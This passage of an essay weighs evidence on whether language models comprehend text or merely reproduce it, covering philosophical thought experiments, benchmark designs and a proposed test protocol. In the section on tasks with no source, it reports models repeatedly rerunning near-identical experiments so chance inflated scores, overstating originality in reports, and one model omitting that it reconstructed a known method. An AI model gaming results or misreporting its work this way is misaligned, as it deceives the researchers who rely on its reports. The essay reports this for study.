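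More copies would not necessarily help. A model with a reliable copying mechanism will probably copy the second passage if it copied the first, so the later copies add very little evidence. Ten exact copies would raise the estimate to about 63 percent only if each were independent evidence.

An examiner's confidence after a repetition also depends on their confidence before it. When a healthy English speaker repeats an English sentence, we usually assume they understood it, mostly because we know that English speakers generally understand ordinary sentences. If we were already 98 percent sure, the repetition would raise the estimate only to about 98.1 percent. We have no comparable experience with models, so the same repetition can leave us very unsure.

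Understanding may not make an exact copy more likely. After losing its token heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence from *Pale Fire* and kept much of the meaning, but it would have failed a test that required an exact match. If models that understand a passage tend to rephrase it, an exact copy could be slight evidence against understanding.

### Matching an answer the model has never seen

When a model's output matches an answer that was in neither its prompt nor its training data, the model cannot have copied or recited it. If the answer is long, the match is also very unlikely to be luck.

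Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model matches the examiner's exact wording 5 percent of the time if it understands the task and 0.01 percent of the time if it doesn't. The first figure is low because a good answer can be phrased in many ways. A match would raise the estimated probability that the model understands from 50 to about 99.8 percent, while a failure to match would lower it only to about 49 percent. An exact match can therefore be excellent evidence of understanding even when a failure to match is almost no evidence against it.

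Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) reported some matches of this kind in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described fictional languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two versions of Qwen without giving any examples of correct output. The languages combined rare features with others not found in any known language, so familiar patterns often led to the wrong answer. The researchers collected 50 outputs from each model for each set of rules. Performance varied a great deal, but some translations exactly matched complex answer keys.

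Zimmerman and colleagues describe this as evidence that models can use the meaning of an instruction, but not that they understand it as people do. A match is informative only if it is long or unusual enough, since very short answers can match by chance.

A model that learned a form of addition shows why it matters whether a correct answer was in the training data. The numbers wrapped around at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so 55 + 71 equalled 13. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that the model at first got nearly all the sums in its training data right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

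The model could produce the same answer, "13", from memory early in training and by calculation later. Researchers could tell which method it was using by testing it on sums it had not seen in training. They also examined the model's components and found that it had learned to represent numbers as rotations around a circle. By switching off the components that did this, they could measure how well the model performed from memory alone.

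### Being able to echo and only echoing

Models' ability to echo text does not show that they only echo, though some sceptics conclude this. Healthy people can repeat a nonsense word such as "blorf", and they can also understand sentences.

If an examiner using the invented probabilities discovers that a model copied its answer from the prompt, the answer no longer counts in favour of understanding. The examiner should return the estimate to about 50 percent, where it started, rather than to zero. To go lower, the examiner would need evidence that the model failed a task that a model with understanding would probably pass.

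There is also evidence that models do more than reproduce their training data. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, cite a study of the 2019 model GPT-2. Sequences of up to four words in its output often appeared in its training data, but most longer sequences were new. New wording does not prove understanding, however. GPT-2 also wrote that "everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics", which is grammatical but makes little sense.

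Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that simple and sophisticated mechanisms exist side by side in the same model. They think we should ask which mechanism produced a particular answer. This approach fits the evidence on copying better than a single verdict on everything a model does.

### Block's machine and Searle's room

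In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined the most extreme case of a machine that only echoes. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin that way, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats this search each time the person replies.

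Block's machine would respond sensibly to anything, but he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games may be brilliant, but they are no evidence of his own ability. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

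Block argues that such a machine would show that good answers do not guarantee intelligence even if nobody could build it, because it only has to be logically possible. He estimates from rough figures that an hour of conversation would require about 10^1500 entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

No real machine could store every conversation, so sensible answers to a wide range of freely chosen questions are good evidence against pure lookup. They do not rule out a smaller store combined with clever tricks, which Block also considers.

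In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines that he is locked in a room with Chinese texts and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to the symbols he receives. Without his knowing it, the symbols he receives are stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's.

Searle could not answer the questions by repeating the story. In his example, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. A reader who is asked whether the man ate the hamburger has to infer that he did not. Searle could give the right answer in Chinese by following the rules, without knowing that the story was about food.

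Some critics reply that the whole system of man, rules and texts understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The man would then be the whole system, and Searle thinks he would still understand no Chinese. The critics can reply that the memorised system understands Chinese even if the man does not, but Searle says this assumes what they need to prove.

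Searle's room differs from transcortical aphasia because the man in it passes the comprehension test. In the probability example, a correct answer was good evidence because a model without understanding would give it only 20 percent of the time. Searle would say that the right program could give it 90 percent of the time without understanding. In that case, the answer would not change the estimate.

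This disagreement is partly about what comprehension is. If comprehension means being able to use the meaning of words to answer questions and draw inferences, the system in the room has at least some of it. Searle also requires knowing that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. No test of written answers alone could settle the question for him.

### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. On their account, understanding an expression means working out that intention, which usually concerns something outside language.

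"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) presents a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps into the cable and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place.

The octopus can manage small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to respond that way to similar messages. A reads meaning into the reply and notices nothing wrong. But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help. It also could not pick a coconut out of a group of objects, much like a patient who can repeat a word but not point to what it names.

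Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar request for help with a bear, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots usually give sensible advice in such situations, which weakens the prediction that a system trained on text would fail at these tasks. It does not refute the whole argument, which concerns systems trained only on linguistic form, because developers now also train many models on images and on tasks with graded answers.

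Some researchers reject their definition of meaning. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that critics who insist that meaning must connect with the world are imposing the requirements of their own theories. On its account, language consists of texts and the relations within them, so a model that has mastered those relations has mastered language. This account does not settle whether the model can use language to deal with anything else.

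In 2021, Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the phrase describes systems that join pieces of language according to probability, without reference to meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a warning not to infer understanding from fluent language alone. The four-step argument supports that warning, at least for verbatim output.

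People also use the phrase for the stronger claim that models can only ever match superficial patterns. Zimmerman and colleagues designed their experiment to test that claim, and the exact translations count against it. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) also objects that models that reason step by step can gain information from their own earlier output, which parrots cannot do.

### Fluent language and the ability to use it

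Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, including grammar. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of events and understanding other people.

Mahowald and colleagues support the distinction between language and thought with evidence from aphasia. Some people with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language but can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about causes. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that being good at language does not imply being good at thinking. They think it is also a mistake to infer from a model's poor reasoning that it is a poor model of language.

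Their examples include the sentence "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". Models could recognise the correct form of such sentences, but had trouble inferring that if the syntax improves, the semantics does too. These were older models. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, note that further training has since greatly improved models' reasoning.

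Mahowald and colleagues count knowledge of word meanings, and of how sentences combine them, as part of formal competence. A patient who repeats "The boys are playing" without knowing what boys are has therefore lost some formal competence too. So an exact copy is weak evidence of formal competence, and even weaker evidence of the ability to use language in the world.

Hanna and colleagues looked for the same division inside five language models. For each of ten tasks, they identified the smallest set of connections sufficient to perform it. The sets for formal and functional tasks overlapped little, but so did the sets for different formal tasks, which counts against a single language network like the one researchers have described in the brain. However, the connections for one formal task worked better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. The models therefore showed some separation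 between formal and functional tasks, but not a clear one.

### Internal structure as evidence of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that some of the structures inside models are forms of understanding. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected. On this view, a model has a basic kind of understanding if it links different descriptions of the same thing, a second kind if it represents facts about the world, and the highest kind if it finds a principle that unites many facts. Their main example of the highest kind is the model that learned to add by rotation.

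Their example of the basic kind is a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. It appears when the model processes pictures of the bridge or descriptions of it in different languages. When researchers greatly strengthened the pattern and asked the model about its own physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The pattern therefore influences what the model writes.

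Othello-GPT is a test case for whether a language model represents facts about a changing situation. It was trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers withheld about a quarter of the possible games from training, and the model still produced legal moves in them. They could also read the state of the board from its internal activity, with error rates as low as 1.7 percent.

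Kenneth Li, one of the researchers, compares the model to a crow that hears people calling out their moves and begins to call out legal moves itself. The crow might only be repeating sounds. But if we found seeds laid out in the pattern of the board, and the crow's calls changed when we moved the seeds, it would be hard to deny that the crow was keeping track of the game.

This is better evidence than a matching output because it shows how the model arrives at its moves. It would not persuade Searle, who denies that any program is enough for understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may satisfy one of several accounts of machine understanding and fail another. Othello is also much simpler than the world that people talk about, with only 64 squares and nothing hidden from the players. Even in Othello, Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its record of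 the board towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough to find a legal move.

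## Tests that separate reproduction from comprehension

A correct answer is good evidence of comprehension only if a model without comprehension would rarely give it, as the probability example showed. Researchers can meet this condition by changing a task so that reproducing text no longer gives the right answer. The table shows five ways to do this.

| Test | Example | Reproduction alone produces | Comprehension produces |
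|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sentence | Copy "Milk is black", then say what is wrong with it | An exact copy, and no answer to the question | An exact copy, and the answer that milk is white |
| Fact without shared words | A long text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House. Which character has been to Dresden? | No name, or a name from a sentence that resembles the question | Yuki |
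| Altered problem | Two cars leave different cities and drive away from each other. When do they meet? | About 2.3 hours, the answer to the usual problem | They never meet |
| Changed form | Choose the picture that matches "The spoon is in the cup" | The sentence again | The right picture |
| No source | Prove something that nobody has proved | A familiar method that does not work | A valid proof |

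### Faulty sentences to copy

The patients in the 1978 study by Davis and colleagues corrected small grammatical errors when they repeated sentences, but left false and impossible statements unchanged. A language model that follows an instruction to copy exactly should reproduce every error, whether or not it understands the sentence, so the examiner also has to ask a question such as "Is anything wrong with this sentence?"

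Models sometimes correct text that they are supposed to reproduce. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, studied this in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. They altered about 5 percent of the characters in ordinary web text, turned each text into a page image and had 15 systems transcribe it. In one version they scrambled the inner letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". They asked the general-purpose models to extract all the text and did not mention errors.

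The table shows what six of the systems did with the scrambled English words. The last column is the product of the other two, so it is approximate.

| System | Scrambled words transcribed wrongly | Share of these errors that restored the original word | Scrambled words silently corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% |
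| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |

Tesseract, a traditional program that recognises printed characters without a language model, was one of the most accurate systems even though it understands nothing it transcribes. A system needs knowledge of spelling to correct "sdanartd" to "standard", but not to transcribe it as printed.

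Lee and colleagues also highlighted one word on each page and asked a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to read only that word. It restored the original word in 4.9 percent of cases when they scrambled the letters, and in 6 percent when they swapped letters for similar-looking ones. It never did so when they replaced the whole word with random letters, which left nothing to recognise. It corrected up to 10 percent of scrambled words with four to six letters, and none with eight or more. The model put up to twice as much attention weight on a scrambled word as on the intact one, so the scrambling affected its processing even when its answer didn't show it. When the researchers told two models not to correct the text, both still did so, though less often.

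These were spelling errors in images. The study did not include false or impossible statements, so it covers only part of Davis and colleagues' comparison.

Some apparent corrections also change what a speaker said. In *Investigating large language models for their competence in extracting grammatically sound sentences* (2024), models had to extract well-formed sentences from transcripts of spoken Polish. They fixed grammatical errors and typos, but they also changed a woman's "I occupied" to the masculine form. In another case, the speaker broke off after "I understand that…", and the output added that it was about paying by card. An examiner should check whether each change alters the meaning before counting it as a correction.

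Other copying errors have nothing to do with the language in the text. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to copy strings made of only two symbols, such as 0 and 1. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on many strings, and their accuracy was often well below 50 percent on longer ones. In another test, with strings of 1,000 tokens, accuracy fell as the strings became more repetitive. The researchers suggest that the models copy much as induction heads do. In a repetitive string, many earlier passages match the last few tokens, so the model can continue from the wrong one.

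*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) cites an extreme example from earlier research, in which Qwen3.5 was given a string of 300 identical characters to copy and produced 79,984 in one case and 224 in another. The same research found that leading models copy random strings almost perfectly, so the difficulty is not that the text is meaningless. A failure to copy repetitive text is not evidence for or against comprehension.

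*One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) offers a design for the second question. The researchers asked models to sort cases into categories using published grading schemes that contained gaps and overlaps. A model could expose the defect by answering "none" or "several", or silently repair it by picking a single category. One version of the instructions told the model to apply the text exactly as written, and the other told it to act as an experienced grader. If silent repairs disappear under the first version, the model can follow the faulty text and was repairing it only because of the role it had been given.

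An examiner can also ask a model to introduce errors. In an example from *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a model had to put a typo into each of six adjectives and leave the rest of a passage alone, but it changed only some of the adjectives. It may have tended towards correct spelling, or it may have failed to finish the list.

Asking a model what is wrong with a sentence suggests that there is a fault, so the test should include faultless sentences to catch a model that invents one. A model can detect "The boys is playing" from grammar alone, and it might reject "Milk is black" only because "white" follows "milk is" far more often in its training data. A better test sentence contradicts something earlier in the prompt. Suppose a paragraph states that Ana sold her only car in May and has not driven since. The sentence "Ana drove to work in June" is then wrong, although nothing about it is odd on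 its own.

### Finding a fact without shared words

An induction head finds text to copy by matching tokens. Modarressi and colleagues designed the NoLiMa ("no literal matching") test, published in 2025, to make such matches useless. Each item hides one relevant sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks a question that avoids the needle's wording. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle mentions Yuki and the Semper Opera House, and the question is who has been to Dresden. The needle doesn't contain the word "Dresden", so the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden to infer that Yuki has been there.

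*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two small models. The table compares their scores on NoLiMa and QA-1, a question-answering test that also uses long texts but does not remove shared words.

| Model | Test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
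| Qwen2.5-7B | QA-1 | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | QA-1 | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

As the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score fell by more than half, while its QA-1 score fell by only about a tenth. Qwen3-4B lost almost all of its NoLiMa score. Both models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so these results are more useful for understanding the test than for judging what current models can do.

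A model that answers correctly at 4,000 tokens and fails at 32,000 has probably failed to find the needle, because the link between the opera house and Dresden is the same at any length. The decline therefore does not mean that the models understood less in longer texts. Changing how Qwen2.5-7B handles token positions raised its score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7 to 56.5 percent. This supports the explanation, since the change would not teach the model where an opera house is.

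A model may also fail because it lacks the background knowledge. The examiner can check by asking separately which city the Semper Opera House is in, and leave out the item if the model doesn't know.

A model could also pass without working out that people have been to the city they live in. "Semper Opera House" and "Dresden" often occur together, so it could pick Yuki by association. Adding a sentence such as "Omar has always wanted to see the Semper Opera House" would make that harder, because Omar would have the same association with Dresden, but the text would give no reason to think he has been there.

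*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa by requiring the model to cite the sentence that supports its answer, so a lucky guess no longer earns full credit. It also adds a second needle to some texts to state the connecting fact, and in one version this fact is false in the real world. For example, a text might place the Semper Opera House in Lisbon. A model that uses the text should conclude that Yuki has been to Lisbon, while one that relies on its training will still connect her with Dresden.

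Finding one planted sentence also requires only a narrow kind of comprehension. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that such sentences are unrelated to the surrounding text, which makes them easier to find. Understanding a novel usually requires connecting events from many pages.

### Familiar problems with one condition changed

In a common school problem, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour. They meet after 300 / (60 + 70) hours, or about 2.3 hours. If they drive away from each other instead, they never meet. A model that gives 2.3 hours for both versions has followed the familiar solution without using the changed condition.

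This pair comes from RoR-Bench, a set of Chinese-language problems that Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Recitation over Reasoning*. Seventeen people collected puzzles and simple school problems from the internet, then altered each one with as few changes to the wording as possible. Each altered problem had to require a completely different approach, so changing only the numbers did not count. They produced 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images. The researchers use "recitation" to mean reusing a familiar solution, which is broader than reproducing text word for word.

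Each model answered every text problem five times, and GPT-4o marked the answers. For the results in the last column, the prompt also included a guarantee that the problem was correct and an instruction to follow its literal wording.

| Model | Original problems | Altered problems | Altered, with instruction to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
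| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning first | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 13.2% | 13.5% |

Scores fell by 52 percentage points on average. Reasoning before answering did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the altered problems.

A model might have assumed that the altered condition was a mistake and answered the problem the user probably meant to ask. People do this too, and the silent spelling corrections show that models can. Yan and colleagues therefore added the instruction to read literally, and the average drop was still 47 points. However, the instruction itself may have caused some errors. Thirty-two of the text problems have no solution, and assuring a model that a problem is correct could encourage it to look for one. The instruction also made some models too strict. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score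 on the original problems fell from 81.9 to 44.4 percent, and the researchers found that models often began to dispute the meaning of ordinary words such as "fair".

Part of the drop also arises because the researchers picked originals that leading models could already solve, but did not choose the altered versions that way. Some altered problems may be harder. A fairer comparison would add a problem that needs the same reasoning as the altered one but does not resemble a well-known problem. For example, it could describe two snails crawling away from each other along a wall. If a model solves the snail problem but not the altered car problem, it can do the reasoning, and the familiar wording must have misled it.

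Small changes in wording can also introduce ambiguity. The English translation of the altered car problem has the cars travelling "in the opposite directions", which is equally true of cars driving toward each other. A model that answers "2.3 hours" to the English version may therefore have read it correctly. The Chinese phrase is unambiguous because it means moving away from each other.

Mistakes in test questions can make models look much worse than they are. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked the questions and grading of several physics tests. On one test, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered more than 87 percent of the questions that passed the check, compared with a reported score of about 32 percent on the full test. The two scores cover different sets of questions, but the researchers concluded that flawed tests had substantially understated what models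 can do. Altering a problem creates a new question, which needs the same checks.

The models in the table date from early 2025 or before, and no rerun of RoR-Bench on models from 2026 appears to have been published, so the size of the drop is not a reliable measure of current models. *The Riddle Riddle* found in 2026 that models did worse on altered versions of riddles they had memorised, which suggests that the effect has not disappeared.

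### Paraphrasing, translating and acting on a text

A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a sentence but changes the words, so scoring it by the words it shares with the source can favor a wrong answer. If the source is "The nurse thanked the pilot", then "The pilot thanked the nurse" contains exactly the same words but reverses what happened. "The pilot received the nurse's thanks" is a good paraphrase, but it would score lower because it shares fewer words with the source. The examiner should therefore check who thanked whom.

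A model could produce a passable paraphrase by replacing each word with a synonym. Idioms make this harder, because replacing each word of "She let the cat out of the bag" will not produce a sentence about revealing a secret.

Translation has a similar weakness. The patient who could translate "porte" but not identify a door shows that translating single words doesn't require comprehension. Well-known sentences are also poor tests, because the model may have seen a published translation. New sentences with ambiguous words are better. To translate "The bat slept in the cave" and "The bat broke when she hit the ball" into French, a model has to choose between an animal and a piece of sports equipment. Zimmerman and colleagues went further by inventing the target languages, so the models could not have seen a translation.

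An examiner can test comprehension with an instruction that requires no verbal reply. Suppose a model can manage the files on a computer, and the examiner tells it to delete every photograph except the one from the town where Ana was born. The town's name is in a separate note. Repeating the instruction would leave the folder unchanged. To delete the right files, the model must find the town's name and apply the word "except", and the examiner can check the result by opening the folder.

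A failure on such a task is harder to interpret, because the model may lack permission to delete files, just as a patient may have a paralysed arm. The examiner should first check that the model can delete a named file. Very common commands are poor tests of comprehension, since a model may have learned the usual response to the whole phrase.

Examiners can give vision-language models the same picture-choice task they give patients. For "The spoon is in the cup", one wrong picture could show a fork in the cup and another could show a spoon beside the cup, so the model has to use both "spoon" and "in" to choose correctly. With four pictures, guessing is right a quarter of the time. To rule out problems with vision, the examiner can also ask what objects each picture contains.

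The pictures should be new, because models can respond to a familiar image without using the details of the question. One image problem in RoR-Bench is an optical illusion made of identical shaded diamonds. The original question is whether the diamonds as a whole seem to get darker from top to bottom, which they do. The altered question is whether each diamond does, and the answer is no, because each gets darker from bottom to top. GPT-4.5 answered 91 percent of the original image questions correctly and 18 percent of the altered ones. The average drop across all the models was 35 percentage points.

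### Tasks with no source to repeat

A model cannot recite the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. It also cannot recite a solution published after its training if it has no internet access. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, used a problem of the second kind to test whether models could invent a method for training AI. Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the test, chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

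Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, could develop a new method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours. A good result would have shown that a model could find something comparable to SDPO on its own.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, and 15 percent after the researchers allowed for how slowly its method ran. Even that improvement seems to have come from earlier methods the model had learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models ran almost the same experiment repeatedly, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score, and both wrote reports that overstated how original their methods were.

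By the time the researchers finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its report did not mention SDPO, although the model had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorisation, but someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that GPT-6 Astra was the best at inventing methods.

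Knowing about the method was not enough to match its published result. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In another run, the researchers gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it also fell short. Providing the paper made the task a test of acting on a text. A model could have copied any sentence of it and still failed, because it also had to write working code, run experiments and interpret them.

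The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 are weak evidence against comprehension, because a model that understood everything it had read would still often fail this task. Most people who understand machine learning have never invented a training method as good as SDPO.

A success can be much more informative. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed that several checking programs had accepted it.

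Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude could not have recited a proof from its training data. Luck is not a realistic explanation either, because the checkers would have rejected a proof with a single invalid step. Parts of the argument may well have come from published mathematics, as in most proofs, but somebody or something had to find a combination that worked.

It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the model. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) attributes the solution to Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge has written that he steered the search, which began in a simpler setting, and that Claude came up with an essential idea near the end. The proof is therefore evidence about a mathematician and a model working together. Researchers would need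 the record of the exchanges between Alpöge and Claude to find out what the model contributed.

One famous success also does not show how often models fail at similar tasks. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* describes an attempt to solve several open problems in theoretical physics with the kind of AI agents that had succeeded in mathematics. The agents did not fully solve any of them. Most physics problems have no equivalent of Lean, so agents also have more difficulty detecting when an attempt has gone wrong.

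### A worked protocol

None of the five tests compares how well a model understands passages it can recite with how well it understands similar passages it cannot. The following protocol would make this comparison by combining parts of several tests.

1. **Choose the memorised passages.** Take 200 passages of about 150 words from books. Give the model the first 50 tokens of each and keep only passages that it continues with no more than five edits in the next 50 tokens.
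2. **Write the unseen passages.** Have authors write 200 new passages in a similar style, and keep them offline until the test. Check that the model cannot continue them.
3. **Match the difficulty.** Pair the passages by length, sentence length, how common their words are and how many characters they mention. Then have people who know neither set answer the questions with the text in front of them. Replace any pair in which they find one passage clearly harder.
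4. **Write the questions.** For each passage, write two nearly identical statements, one true and one false. They should concern a detail that reviews and study guides are unlikely to discuss, and should share as few words with the passage as possible.
5. **Alter the memorised passages.** Change one phrase in each so that the true statement becomes false and the false one becomes true. Have people check these versions as well.
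6. **Run the tests.** Ask the model to copy each passage from the prompt. In a separate conversation, give it the passage again and ask about each statement on its own.

The statements follow the example of *One Thousand and One Pairs*, in which readers of novels wrote such pairs. If a passage includes the sentence "Marta locked the boathouse and gave the only key to her brother," the two statements could be "Marta's brother can get at the boats" and "Marta's brother cannot get at the boats". To reverse the answers, the examiner would change "gave the only key to" to "took the only key from".

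A pair counts as correct only if the model judges both statements correctly. Random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right, and a model that always answered "true" would score zero.

Newly written passages are safer for the unseen set than published texts. If researchers use published texts, they need a way to check that the model has not already seen them. In a LessWrong discussion, *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, one participant gave models the titles of papers and had them guess the authors' surnames. For one paper with six authors, none of the seven models named any of them in four attempts. A correct guess is a warning sign that the model may have seen the text, but a failure proves little, since a model may reproduce a text without being able to name who wrote it.

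The table shows invented results for five models.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue memorised passages | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Continue unseen passages | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| Copy memorised passages | 99% | 99% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Copy unseen passages | 99% | 98% | 99% | 38% | 99% |
| Questions on memorised passages | 91% | 90% | 27% | 90% | 92% |
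| Questions on unseen passages | 90% | 48% | 26% | 89% | 91% |
| Questions on altered passages | 89% | 9% | 24% | 88% | 90% |

Every model scores 100 percent in the first row because the examiner selected only passages on which they all did. With 200 pairs of statements in each set, a difference of less than about six percentage points between two scores near 90 percent could easily be due to chance.

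Model A answers questions equally well whether or not it has memorised the passage, and when a passage is altered, its answers follow the altered version. It can therefore use the meaning of what it reads, and its ability to recite was no reason to doubt its comprehension.

Model B does well on memorised passages, much worse on unseen ones, and worse than guessing on altered ones. Its score of 9 percent on the altered passages means it usually gave the answers that were right for the original text. It probably relied on what it had learned about the books in training instead of the passage in the prompt. Someone who tested it only on famous books would greatly overestimate how well it reads.

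Model C reproduces everything but answers true-or-false questions no better than chance. Of the five models, it most resembles a person with transcortical sensory aphasia. Before drawing that conclusion, the examiner should check that the model can handle the question format, for example by giving it the sentence "The cup is red" and asking whether "The cup is red" is true. If it fails this check too, the problem may be how it answers true-or-false questions.

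Model D answers questions about unseen passages well but cannot copy them accurately. Llama-2-7b behaved somewhat like this after it lost its token heads. An output-matching test would rank Model D below Model C, even though only Model D can use what it reads.

Model E can continue 41 percent of the passages that were supposed to be new to it. Either some of these passages must have been in its training data, or they contain standard wording that appears elsewhere. The examiner can compare the model's question scores across the two sets only after replacing those passages and repeating the test.
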